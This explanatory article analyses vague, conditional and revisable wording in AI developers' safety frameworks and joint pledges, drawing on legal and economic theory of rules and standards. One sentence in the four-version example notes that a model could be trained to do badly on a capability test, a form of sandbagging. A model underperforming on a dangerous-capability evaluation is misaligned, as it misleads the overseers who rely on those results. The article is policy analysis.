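# Vague and conditional wording in AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

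## What do vague terms and conditions look like in an AI safety commitment?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about how it will handle the dangers of its products. The company might promise to check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, to guard the model against theft, or to hold back a release until its protections work. One main form is the safety framework, a developer's own document about how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. The other is the joint pledge, a single text that several companies sign, usually at a government's invitation.

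Companies write most of these promises themselves. Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) that the companies are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". How demanding a promise is depends a good deal on small differences in wording. One company may promise "adequate" protections and another may promise to block 99 of every 100 test attacks. Both may be equally careful, but an outsider can much more easily tell if the second breaks its promise.

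### Vague, ambiguous and general wording

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002) defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Tall" is the usual example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the case of a man of 180 centimetres, whose height is known but who is neither tall nor short in any absolute sense. "Vehicle" is vague too, since a car is plainly a vehicle but people disagree about an elevator, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. Vague words still have clear cases. A man of two metres is tall by anyone's standards, and a company that promises "adequate safeguards" but installs none has clearly broken its promise. If it installs some, it may be unclear whether they are adequate.

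More information can settle some doubts. A person lifting a suitcase may not know whether it weighs more than 23 kilograms, but they can find out by weighing it. A later version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these doubts, which are relative to one way of finding out, from absolute borderline cases, such as the maximum height of a short man, which no inquiry could settle. An AI commitment can contain both. More testing may show whether a model can write working attack code, but it can't show whether the protections against that code are "adequate" until somebody decides what level of protection is enough.

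The legal primer *Vagueness and Ambiguity* (2010) defines an ambiguous term as one with two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be perfectly clear. "Biweekly", for example, can mean twice a week or every two weeks. In the sentence "we test every model before deployment", "deployment" could mean the first sale to a customer or the first use by the company's own staff, which could come months earlier. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language, calls ambiguity invariably a disease in drafting, but he thinks vagueness is often useful when a drafter wants breadth. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, since one vague expression can stand for many more precise ones. The lawyers' distinction is more useful for reading safety commitments because the two problems need different fixes. A drafter can fix ambiguity by choosing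 one meaning, but fixing vagueness requires a cut-off, or at least a named person to decide doubtful cases.

A general term differs from a vague one because it can cover many different things and still leave hardly any doubtful cases. "No glass containers by the pool" covers bottles, jars and tumblers, and swimmers can tell what it bans. "Every model we release" is general in the same way.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, also called a bright-line rule, has its content fixed in advance, as in "do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour". A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content when someone applies it. A camera can detect speeding, but a judge or jury has to consider the rain, the traffic and the driver's eyesight to decide afterwards what care would have been reasonable. The distinction overlaps with vagueness, but rules can be vague too.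 For example, "no vehicles in the park" has the form of a rule but leaves it unclear whether a mobility scooter is allowed. A standard needs someone to apply it, and in a safety framework that is, in the first instance, the company that made the promise rather than a court.

### Qualifiers, and what each one weakens

A qualifier is a word or clause that weakens or limits a promise. The table, which uses invented wording, adds one qualifier at a time to the promise "we will test each model before release". For each version, it lists what a critic would have to prove to show that the company broke its promise.

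| What the qualifier weakens | Invented wording | What a critic would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | "We will test each model sufficiently before release." | That the testing fell below a level that nobody has fixed |
| Effort | "We aim to test each model before release." | That the company did not really try |
| State of mind | "We will test each model that we believe, in good faith, to be dangerous." | What the company believed at the time |
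| Condition | "We will test each model before release unless a rival has already released a similar one." | That no similar model was out |
| Revision | "We will test each model before release. We may update this policy." | That the old text still applied on the day of the release |

A critic has to prove something different for each row. If the commitment says "sufficiently", the critic can at least argue from the test results. If it says "we believe", the company has kept its promise as long as it honestly believed its model was harmless, however foolish that belief was. Test results are then only indirect evidence, and any direct proof would be in the company's internal messages.

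Safety frameworks use conditions throughout, committing the company to take a certain action if a model has a certain capability. An "if" of this kind triggers a duty, while an "unless" usually releases the company from one. Either can be precise or vague. For example, "unless a rival has already released a similar one" sounds factual, but its meaning depends on how similar the rival's model has to be.

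### One promise in four versions

Here is an invented promise about dangerous biological knowledge, loosened step by step.

1. "We will not release a model that scores above 60 percent on Test T until an outside laboratory confirms that our filters block at least 99 of the 100 requests on List L. We will publish both results on the day of release."
2. "We will not release a model that scores above 60 percent on Test T until we have put adequate safeguards in place. We will publish the score."
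3. "We will not release a model that we believe poses a serious biological risk unless we judge that our safeguards sufficiently reduce it."
4. "We aim to release our models responsibly, and we may update our approach as the science develops."

An outsider can check the first version with two numbers and a date. If the model scored 64 and the laboratory counted 97 blocked requests, the release broke the promise, whatever the company intended. The sentence about publication matters as much as the numbers, because without it outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. Precision also has drawbacks. A model that scores 59 falls outside the rule even if it is dangerous in some way that Test T misses, and a company could train a model to do badly on that test.

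The trigger in the second wording is still a rule, so outsiders can tell whether the duty to install safeguards applied and whether safeguards exist. But except in extreme cases, people can disagree about whether those safeguards are adequate, and the promise has no provision for who decides.

The third version no longer has a trigger that the public can observe. Suppose independent researchers show, a week after release, that a student can get a usable weapon recipe out of the model. This would show that the model is dangerous, but not that the company broke its promise, because the company promised only to act on its own beliefs and judgments. To show a breach, a critic would need minutes or emails in which the company's staff concluded that the risk was serious and the safeguards too weak.

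Under the fourth version, an outsider can check whether the company has changed its document, but no particular release would clearly breach the commitment without evidence that the company never had the aim.

A company could behave the same way under all four wordings, but the wording determines what outsiders can find out and prove. It may also affect what employees can insist on when a launch date is close.

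### How the parts of a safety framework connect

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which divides the policies into nine recurring elements. Six parts are enough to follow a single model through a policy: threshold, test, safeguards, decision, exception and revision.

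A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards are supposed to take effect. Developers derive thresholds from threat models, which are plausible routes from a model to a catastrophe. The most common threat models on METR's list are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Tests then measure how close a model is to a threshold. Safeguards either secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) or limit what users can get the model to do. Someone in the company then decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. An exception lets the company depart from this process in stated circumstances, and a revision clause lets it change the process.

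Suppose a framework has a threshold for models that "significantly" help beginners make a biological weapon. Testers give a harmless practice task to two groups of beginners. The group with the model completes six of ten steps on average, and the group without it completes five. The company has to judge whether that difference is significant. If it decides the difference isn't, the model stays below the threshold, and the company doesn't have to add safeguards, make a release decision under the framework, or invoke an exception. Most developers leave their thresholds somewhat vague. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

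An exact threshold is not enough if the promise to test is vague. A model may score below 60 percent with one attempt per question and no tools, but above 70 percent with ten attempts and a web browser. Specialists call the effort to get a model's full performance "elicitation". METR found provisions on elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies, fewer than for any other element it looked for.

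Vague wording later in a commitment can affect how much a company must do and who decides. Once a model has crossed the threshold, "appropriate" safeguards could mean an easily bypassed filter or a month of attack testing by outsiders. At the decision stage, a phrase such as "if leadership considers the remaining risk acceptable" makes the outcome depend on what a few executives think rather than on the model itself. METR counted conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development in eight.

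An exception or a revision clause can undermine exact wording elsewhere in a framework. A company might set numerical thresholds, fixed tests and named safeguards, but also permit release in "exceptional circumstances". A revision clause goes further, because a company can raise a threshold shortly before its next model would reach it and then comply fully with the new text. All twelve policies had provisions for updating. Such provisions are hard to avoid when the science moves this fast, so the important details are who must approve a change, how much notice the public gets, and whether the new text can apply to a model already in testing. METR's counts record which parts are present but not how firmly each company worded them.

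### The commitments from 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House. One was for security testing before release, to be done "in part" by independent experts, but it did not specify how large a part. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A year later, MIT Technology Review found better testing practices but described the commitments as unenforceable. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the companies' answers for the magazine, thought it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps anyway.

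The first company framework also dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. The deadline was a rule that outsiders could check. In December 2025, METR's list still included only twelve frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories were missing from it.

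Publishing a framework then started to become a legal requirement. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois had approved a similar bill by June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a policy research centre in Washington. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commit to defining risk tiers that are "appropriate" and "measurable", which combines a standard with something closer to a rule. Developers still write the frameworks themselves under all of these measures.

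Six companies returned to the White House on 29 September 2026, where the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities alongside President Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The commitment created no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. Anyone can check whether a company has named a board committee, but it is harder to check whether its controls are "robust", as the commitment requires. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the companies' duties as explicit and clear,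 yet asks what agency or document would determine whether the controls are robust.

The newest joint pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and set up ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Ten AI companies backed the pledge, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* added that it was not yet clear how the pledge would be enforced.

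## Why do private rule-making bodies write vague rules?

Rivals making a joint pledge must accept the same text, which may depend on a word as vague as "robust". Something similar happens in the private groups that write model laws for American courts and states. In *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz and Scott (1995) traced much of the vagueness in those laws to the way the groups draft and vote. They argued that the groups' choice between a rule and a standard depends much more on procedure than on which one suits the policy. Legal scholars had mostly assumed that lawmakers chose whichever suited the policy. The article is about commercial law and predates the first AI safety pledges by almost three decades, so applying it to them requires some argument.

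### Who drafts and who votes

The American Law Institute (ALI) is a society of lawyers, judges and academics that chooses its own members. It publishes "restatements", which set out the rules of a field such as contract law, based partly on decided cases and partly on the members' view of what the rules ought to be. Restatements don't bind courts, but lawyers widely think that courts are more likely to follow a rule that appears in one. The other body in the theory, now called the Uniform Law Commission, is made up of commissioners from each state. It stresses that it can only propose statutes, which have no effect until a state legislature adopts them. Of the 322 commissioners in 1992, about half were in private practice, a quarter were state officials or employees and 14 percent taught law, according to a count that Overby (1996) reproduces in *Modeling UCC Drafting*. Together, the two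 bodies wrote the Uniform Commercial Code, a long statute on sales, bank payments, secured loans and other business dealings.

In the American Law Institute (ALI), a governing council decides whether a restatement is worth writing. The president then picks a reporter, usually an academic in the field, who drafts it with associate reporters and an advisory group. The council can ask for changes before the draft goes to the full membership. The members meet for one week a year and spend at most a day and a half on any one subject, so they have little time to examine a long text written by specialists.

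Schwartz and Scott studied private rule-making bodies using structure-induced equilibrium theory, a method from political science. The analyst works out what each participant wants, lists the steps a proposal must pass, and derives which proposals survive. In their account, the drafters of a reform are mostly academics who want to change the law far more than the median member does (the member in the middle, whose vote decides a close question). If the drafters state the reform plainly, members can see how far it goes and vote it down. If the draft only requires people to act "reasonably", a member who dislikes the reform can hope that courts will change little, while the drafters hope that courts will change a lot. Scott (2002) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* that reformers propose vague rules when they can't get clear ones adopted.

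The 1995 article made three predictions:

1. Private legislatures have a strong bias towards the status quo and reject significant reform.
2. They often produce highly abstract rules that leave a great deal to the courts.
3. They produce clear, bright-line rules mostly when one interest group dominates the process, and those rules usually favour that group.

The third prediction depends on what happens after the vote. A bank that has won a point in the drafting committee doesn't want to lose it later in court, and a precise text leaves the judge little room for interpretation.

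The theory's prediction is less clear when organised groups compete. Scott argues that each group can block the others' proposals but can't pass its own, so the old law stays. He attributes vague rules to projects that outside interest groups left alone. But Schwartz (2002), in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, summarises the same theory as predicting either standards or paralysis when groups compete. The difference matters for AI pledges because their signatories are organised rivals.

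### A vote with three blocs

A vague text can pass where every precise text fails. Suppose a body of 90 members is rewriting the law on how a seller must test a machine before selling it. The members form three blocs of 30. Lawyers for large manufacturers want a test in the seller's own laboratory, lawyers for small manufacturers want a certificate from an outside laboratory, and lawyers for buyers want a trial run at the buyer's premises. A text needs 46 votes to pass, and if none gets them, the old law stays.

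Each bloc values its own method at +4 compared with the old law, and either of the other methods at −1. Everyone expects a court interpreting "reasonable testing" to be equally likely to choose any of the three methods.

| Text put to the vote | Large manufacturers | Small manufacturers | Buyers | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test in the seller's laboratory | +4 | −1 | −1 | 30 |
| Certificate from an outside laboratory | −1 | +4 | −1 | 30 |
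| Trial run at the buyer's premises | −1 | −1 | +4 | 30 |
| "Reasonable testing" | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | 90 |

The vague text wins because each bloc has a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, which gives an expected gain of (4 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. This result doesn't require any bloc to overestimate its chances in court. If each bloc did expect judges to favor its reading, the vague text would be even more popular.

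Small changes to the example illustrate the other two predictions. If a bloc would lose 3 rather than 1 under somebody else's method, "reasonable testing" is worth (4 − 3 − 3) ÷ 3, or about −0.67, to each bloc, and the old law stays in place. If the large manufacturers held 50 of the 90 seats, they would pass their own precise text, which is worth 4 to them, and would have no reason to risk a judge choosing another method.

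The example assumes that the blocs can't trade votes. If there were two such clauses, the large manufacturers and the buyers could agree to support each other, with each side getting its own text on one clause. Each would gain 4 on one clause and lose 1 on the other, for a total of 3, compared with about 1.33 from two vague clauses, and the statute would contain two precise rules. The argument therefore depends heavily on Scott's claim that such trading, or logrolling, does not happen in private legislatures. Mooney (2002) reports in *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"* that two other commercial lawyers, Peter Alces and David Frisch, questioned that claim.

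### What happened to the Uniform Commercial Code

The main evidence for the theory is a contrast within the Code. Article 2, on the sale of goods, had taken its present form by 1952. Karl Llewellyn, a law professor, led the drafting with a group of fellow reformers whose views differed greatly from those of the voting members. Scott notes that the article is famous for open-ended, undefined terms such as "reasonableness", "good faith" and "unconscionability". Overby quotes Llewellyn saying of the Code in 1953 that "there are so many beautiful ideas I tried to get in", but that the others had voted him down. This fits the theory, although losing votes doesn't prove that he chose vague words as second best.

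By contrast, the revisions of Article 3 (on cheques and similar instruments), Article 4 (on bank deposits and collections) and Article 9 (on secured loans) contain detailed, bright-line rules, which Schwartz and Scott attribute to the influence of banks and secured lenders. Critics of the revised Articles 3 and 4 likewise accused their sponsors of favouring banks over consumers. Overby defended the two articles, arguing that the critics wrongly assumed everyone agreed on the purpose of the revisions. She considered the drafters' reluctance to take on consumer protection largely consistent with the original Code. If she is right, rules that suit banks could also result from drafters following tradition.

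The attempt to revise Article 2 is better evidence, because Schwartz and Scott presented their predictions before they knew the outcome. The two professors in charge of the revision heard the predictions at a conference in January 1994 and strongly disputed them. Industry and consumer representatives then deadlocked over the main proposals. The sponsors reduced the project from "revisions" to "amendments", and the two professors, who had worked on it for over a decade, resigned in protest. In August 2001 the uniform law commissioners rejected even the reduced version by 89 votes to 53. Two decades later, Schwartz and Scott (2021) wrote in *Obsolescence* that nobody had materially amended Article 2 since the 1950s.

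The 1995 article describes its evidence as "composed largely of anecdote and impression" and limited to business law. Its analysis covers only issues that involve value choices and matter enough to attract interest groups. In 2002 Schwartz again called the data impressionistic, but he thought the theory had held up. He wrote that it had predicted that the revised Article 9 would consist mainly of rules, that any Article 2 revision to pass would consist mainly of standards, and that the ALI's restatement on product liability would choose standards so empty that they kept the status quo. He added that no critic had offered a rival theory that predicted as much. His point is fair, but it gives the theory only limited support because there are only a handful of cases, the theory's supporters classified them, and the revised Article 2 never became law.

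George Triantis, another contract scholar, thought the theory persuasive but hard to test. *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms* (Triantis 2002) points out that showing politics made Article 2 too vague requires knowing how vague a good sales law should be, and nobody has a benchmark for this. Triantis suggested comparing Article 2 with sales law elsewhere. At first glance, vague default rules seemed at least as common in jurisdictions where no private legislature helped write them. The cause might then be academic drafters, or any drafters with no financial interest in precision, working without a dominant interest group. Triantis also observed that businesses routinely write "best efforts" and "good faith" into their own contracts, so the reformers may have copied commercial practice. Scott's evidence points the other way, since many firms have opted out of Article 2 in favour of trade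 association rules and private arbitration. Both observations could be true, for different firms or for different clauses in the same contract.

According to Mooney's summary, other critics, Alces and Frisch, replied that members debate at length and consider position papers, so they are not at the mercy of the experts. Committee members might also favour a revision simply because they want better law. Mooney doubted that the theory predicts much. These objections weaken the explanation from ignorance more than the explanation from disagreement, because in the three-bloc example every member understands every text and the precise texts still fail.

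### How far the theory fits AI companies

Of the AI companies' commitments, joint pledges match this example most closely. The three blocs could be three AI developers, one with a large testing team of its own, one that relies on outside evaluators, and one that lets anyone download its models. A clause that prescribes any one company's way of testing would put the other two at a disadvantage, but all three could agree to "reasonable testing". The example is also consistent with the exact deadline for publishing frameworks that companies accepted in Seoul in 2024, because a date may burden every company about equally and so give them less to dispute.

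Voluntary pledges are different, though, because nobody can outvote a company and a developer can always stay out, as Google and Meta did with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The organiser therefore has to choose between a demanding text with few signatures and a looser one with many, so the pressure towards vagueness comes from wanting signatures rather than needing a majority. Voluntary pledges also lack the academic reformers, although a government that invites companies to sign may play a similar part if it wants more than they would offer unprompted. Testing this would require comparing successive drafts of a pledge to see whether precise clauses disappeared after a particular company objected.

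Snyder's *Private Lawmaking* defines private lawmaking as one private group making rules for much larger groups. A company that writes its own safety framework, however, makes rules for itself. It has no rivals to satisfy or members to persuade, and its interests dominate the drafting almost completely. Taken at face value, the third prediction therefore implies that safety frameworks should contain clear rules that favour the company. Yet METR found that most developers leave their capability thresholds somewhat vague.

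This does not quite refute the theory, in which a dominant group wants precise text because a judge will apply it. A company that applies its own text has no judge to restrain, so it lacks this motive for precision. But the theory can't explain why the company writes vaguely either, so Schwartz and Scott have not shown that companies left to themselves write vague promises. Explaining that requires looking at a single drafter's own incentives.

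The theory fits an AI company less well than the ALI because a chief executive can overrule any group inside the company, and no one in the ALI has that power. Groups inside the company might still act as blocs. Safety researchers might want a firm threshold, while the product team wants freedom to launch and the lawyers want nothing that a plaintiff could quote. The researchers would then resemble Llewellyn's reformers, settling for "adequate" because they could not get a number. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders rarely see the drafts that would confirm it.

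The third prediction may become more relevant as laws such as California's require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, because someone outside the company could then interpret the text. By Schwartz and Scott's reasoning, the company would have more reason to write exact thresholds and to set them where its own models are unlikely to reach them. More precise wording would therefore not by itself indicate a stronger promise.

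### When no court fills in the standard

Courts gradually clarify vague words in the Uniform Commercial Code. When a judge decides what "reasonable" meant for one shipment of goods, lawyers in later disputes can argue from that decision. Under a voluntary pledge, each company decides for itself what the word requires and may never publish its reasoning, so no similar body of precedent develops.

The lack of a court also changes the voting. In the harsher version of the example, where a bloc loses 3 under another bloc's method, all 90 members voted against "reasonable testing" when there was a court. Without one, each bloc can sign the text and carry on with its own method. The vague text is now worth up to 4 to everyone (somewhat less if part of that value came from forcing the others to follow), and it passes unanimously. Rivals who would have deadlocked over an enforceable standard can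 therefore readily agree on an unenforceable one, but the status quo bias remains because their agreement need not change what any of them does.

Reformers also gain less from vague wording in a voluntary pledge than in rules that courts apply. A law professor who accepts "good faith" in place of a clear rule can hope that judges will eventually read the rule into it. A government that accepts "robust controls" in a pledge can hope for a similar result only if it or an auditor interprets the words, or a later law defines them.

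Customers could do some of this work. *The New Self-Governance* (2017) examines private standards in six industries, including coffee, lumber and artificial DNA, and argues that competition among a few large firms can make them answerable to a "shadow electorate" of consumers. Most of these standards depend on big retailers' and manufacturers' leverage over their suppliers. A bank or hospital that buys access to an AI model might likewise insist on a particular test. But it would bargain over the risks it cares about, such as leaked records, while a biological weapon made with a model's help would mostly harm people who never bought access to the model.

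The absence of a court also affects how a promise gets updated. According to Schwartz and Scott's 2021 article, courts update commercial law slowly, and the generalist private bodies that wrote Article 2 and the contract restatements cannot update their rules at all. Vague wording is only a partial remedy. Article 2 requires goods to be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used", which worked well when sellers sold standard goods to large numbers of similar buyers. Many sellers now make goods to order, which may have no ordinary purpose, and they commonly disclaim the warranty. The interest groups behind specialised commercial statutes update them quickly, but in their own favour. A joint pledge is more like Article 2, since changing it means going back to every signatory. A company can revise its own framework without asking anyone, which makes the framework more like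 the specialised statutes.

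## Why would a company leave its own promises vague?

A company doesn't need anyone's vote to adopt its own safety framework, so its reasons for preferring "adequate" to a number must depend on how each wording would help or hurt it. Economists who study law have mostly examined the choice between vague and precise wording in statutes and contracts. They have found both self-interested and respectable reasons for vagueness, and either kind could lead a company to write the same sentence in a framework.

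### Deciding now or deciding later

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, argued in 1992 that the choice between a rule and a standard should depend on whether it is cheaper to work out what a legal command requires in advance, as a rule does, or after the event, as a standard does. Scott and Triantis (2006) summarise the implication in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*: a standard tends to be better when drafting is expensive and enforcement is cheap, and drafting is expensive when one text has to cover many different situations.

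How often the question comes up also matters, because a company has to write a rule only once. Suppose an exact test for dangerous models costs 100 to work out and 1 to apply to each new model. A standard such as "adequate testing" costs 10 to write, but deciding what is adequate costs 20 for each model. The rule becomes cheaper at the fifth model, when it has cost 105 in total and the standard has cost 110.

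That sum counts everyone's costs, but the company pays only some of them. If it pays only 5 of the 20 and the other 15 falls on customers, researchers and officials trying to find out whether it kept its word, the vague wording stays cheaper for the company until the twenty-third model. A company could therefore choose wording that is too vague just to save itself money, without meaning to hide anything.

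Kaplow treated who decides what a law requires as a separate question from when that is decided. The distinction is easy to miss in a safety framework because the company usually both writes and interprets the text. The company may have good reason to wait before defining "adequate", but that doesn't show that it should be the one to define the term.

### Drafters who suit themselves

Chiang (2025), in *Private Rules and Standards*, models people who write legal documents for their own benefit, whereas studies of rules and standards in public law tend to assume that the drafter is pursuing the public interest. A self-interested drafter gains from a rule slanted in their favour, but rules take more work to draft than standards, and courts may resist a slanted one. Courts prefer standards, which leave them free to reach a just result, but they put up with some slanted rules because standards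 take more work to apply.

A lease can illustrate the model. Suppose a landlord writes that the tenant loses the whole deposit if the rent is one day late. This suits the landlord, but a judge may refuse to enforce it. The landlord could instead write "unreasonably late", which is quicker to write and less likely to annoy the judge, but the judge might decide that one day late is reasonable.

Now suppose the landlord also decides the disputes. No judge would resist a slanted rule, but the landlord no longer needs a slanted rule, since "unreasonably late" can mean one day for a troublesome tenant and three weeks for a friend. By extension, a company that interprets its own safety promises should favour standards, which take less work to write and let the company slant the decisions instead of the text. This is an inference from Chiang's model, which includes a court, but it fills the gap in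 Schwartz and Scott's theory of private legislatures. It also suggests that the slant will be harder to see. Anyone can object to a one-sided rule as soon as the company publishes it, but "adequate safeguards" looks even-handed until someone learns what the company accepted as adequate.

Thomas (2023) notes in *Rational Contract Design* that whoever interprets a vague term has to decide what it means. A company that interprets its own promise can decide this after it has seen the test results and the launch schedule.

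Readers of a safety framework are also in a weaker position than the parties to a contract. A common argument for clear rules is that people need notice of what a text requires. Chiang points out that this argument fails for a negotiated contract, because the parties already know what is in it. The argument does apply to a safety framework, because the public had no part in negotiating it and reads it to find out what the company will do.

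### What a pledge is worth to the company

When no court is involved, the main deterrent to making a promise vague is that customers, investors, employees and officials may not believe it. An example with invented numbers shows how much their doubt matters.

A hypothetical company is about to promise not to release a model until its safeguards are ready. It would gain 20 in trust from a precise pledge and 15 from a vague one. The safeguards have a 30% chance of being late. If they are, the company would lose 100 by waiting for them, or 50 by releasing the model anyway if somebody proved that it had broken its promise. Critics can always prove a breach of the precise pledge, but they can prove a breach of the vague one only one time in ten.

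Since 50 is less than 100, a company with late safeguards releases the model under either wording.

| Pledge | Trust earned | Expected cost of a proven breach | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 20 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 5 |
| Vague, with a trusting audience | 15 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 50 = 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Vague, with a sceptical audience | 3 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 50 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a trusting audience, the vague pledge is worth far more to the company than the precise one. If the audience discounts the vague pledge from 15 to 3, its net value drops to 1.5 and the precise pledge is worth more. The two are worth the same when the vague pledge earns 6.5 in trust, so the audience has to discount it by more than half before the company would choose the precise wording.

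The company breaks its promise equally often in all three rows. Precise wording gets it caught, but the penalty is too small to make it wait. It would wait only if a proven breach cost more than 100 under the precise text, or more than 1,000 under the vague one. Raising the penalty alone can backfire, though. If a proven breach cost 120, the company would honour a precise pledge, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30 in delays. The precise pledge would then be worth −10, which is worse than promising nothing, while the vague pledge would still be worth 11.4.

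The result also depends on how confident the company is that its safeguards will be ready on time. If the chance of late safeguards were below one in nine, the precise pledge would be worth more even with a trusting audience, because the company would seldom breach it. If confident companies choose precise wording, a vague pledge suggests that the company doubts it will be on time, and people who notice will trust it less. Once a vague pledge is worth only 3, any company with less than about a 38 percent chance of being late does better with a precise one.

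This pressure works only if people compare the wording of different companies' pledges and care about the difference. It is weaker when every company writes "appropriate", since readers then have no precise pledge to compare with the vague ones.

### When nobody can check the numbers

A precisely worded promise is worth little if the audience can't verify it. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. The standard model of cheap talk, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, covers a speaker and a listener whose interests partly differ.

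Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The public knows only what the company tells it, and the company wants the public to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. If people took exact figures at face value, a company at 50 would report 40, so people can't trust exact figures.

Two vague words work better because they give the company no reason to lie. Suppose it rates the danger from 0 to 100 and calls it "low" below 70 and "high" above. People who hear "low" assume the average of that range, which is 35, and people who hear "high" assume 85. The company wants people to believe the danger is 10 points lower than it is, so at exactly 70 it wants them to believe 60. Since 60 is 25 points from both averages, either word suits the company equally well. Below 70 it is better off saying "low", and above 70 it is better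 off saying "high". With a 10-point conflict of interest, no set of three or more words would keep the company honest.

In this model, the company is vague because it has a conflict of interest and nobody can check its claims, but the public still learns something from its vague statements. Ordering the company to publish exact figures without letting anyone inspect its tests would give people numbers they had no reason to believe. The model fits a company's statements about risk ("we judge the remaining risk to be low") better than its promises about future conduct, because people can sometimes see later what the company did.

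### Vague terms that both sides wanted

Businesses also put vague terms into contracts that both sides negotiated with expensive lawyers, so vagueness alone doesn't prove bad faith. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, studied a clause found in most agreements to buy a company, which lets the buyer walk away if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the deal closes. The clause could easily use an exact measure instead, such as the target's share price or quarterly earnings. The $2.65 billion purchase of Goodman Global required the company to earn at least $255 million in 2007 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, but few agreements include such a condition. Lawyers predicted more precise clauses after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the credit crisis of 2008, but Choi and Triantis saw little sign of them.

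Saving on drafting is an unlikely reason for vague terms in large merger agreements. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2023), definitions of "material adverse effect" nearly tripled in average length over two decades as lawyers haggled over almost every detail. Much of the added text consists of exceptions, which often contain vague terms of their own.

Choi and Triantis give several other explanations, two of which could apply inside an AI company. The first is that the people who draft a clause may no longer be involved when it is disputed. A manager who expects to change jobs has little reason to pay lawyers to prevent a lawsuit three years away, and an investment banker whose fee depends on the signing wants the deal signed. The author of a safety framework may likewise have moved on by the time a model reaches a threshold.

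Another explanation is that asking for precision can look bad. A seller who wants to spell out exactly when the buyer may leave seems to expect trouble, so both sides may settle for the usual vague clause, even though a clearer one would be better for everyone. An AI company might similarly hesitate to publish detailed plans for what it would do if its model helped someone make a weapon, if its competitors write only about "responsible deployment". Choi and Triantis find this explanation plausible but incomplete, because the same parties negotiate precise fees for ending the deal, which also draws attention to the possibility that the deal will fail.

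One explanation for vague contract terms is that the expense of a lawsuit can deter weak claims. Suppose a buyer backs out of a deal and the seller could win 100 by suing, at a cost of 40. The court reaches the right answer 70 percent of the time. A seller whose business is sound expects to gain 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30 and sues. A seller whose business has collapsed expects 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10 and doesn't. Only sellers with good claims go to court, even though the court is wrong 30 percent of the time. A fixed earnings threshold might be right more often than the judge, but it would cost nothing to enforce, so sellers would also enforce it when it gave the wrong answer.

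The argument works only if judgments are right more than half the time and legal costs fall within a certain range (between 30 and 70 in this example). A voluntary safety pledge usually involves no court and no plaintiff with 100 at stake. If the company decides whether its own safeguards were "adequate", and always finds that they were, its verdict carries no information about the safeguards. This economic defence of vague contract terms therefore gives little support to vague safety promises, at least until an auditor or a judge makes the final decision on what they mean.

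### When nobody knows the right number yet

A more familiar defence of vagueness is that the drafter doesn't know enough to be precise. Scott and Triantis compare a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with a contract for a widget of "merchantable quality". The first makes weight the test in advance, while the second lets a court decide later whether weight, strength or something else is the best evidence of quality. The parties know their business better than the court will, but the court will know what happened after they signed. Precise terms therefore make sense when a measure will probably stay accurate whatever happens, and vague ones when its accuracy depends on events.

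Many tests of dangerous capabilities are among the doubtful measures. A company that sets a threshold today has to guess how a score on a set of biology questions relates to what a malicious beginner could do in a laboratory, and whether that relationship will hold for models that work differently. Companies also can't calibrate the tests against a real catastrophe of this kind, because none has happened, so the threshold is partly a matter of judgment.

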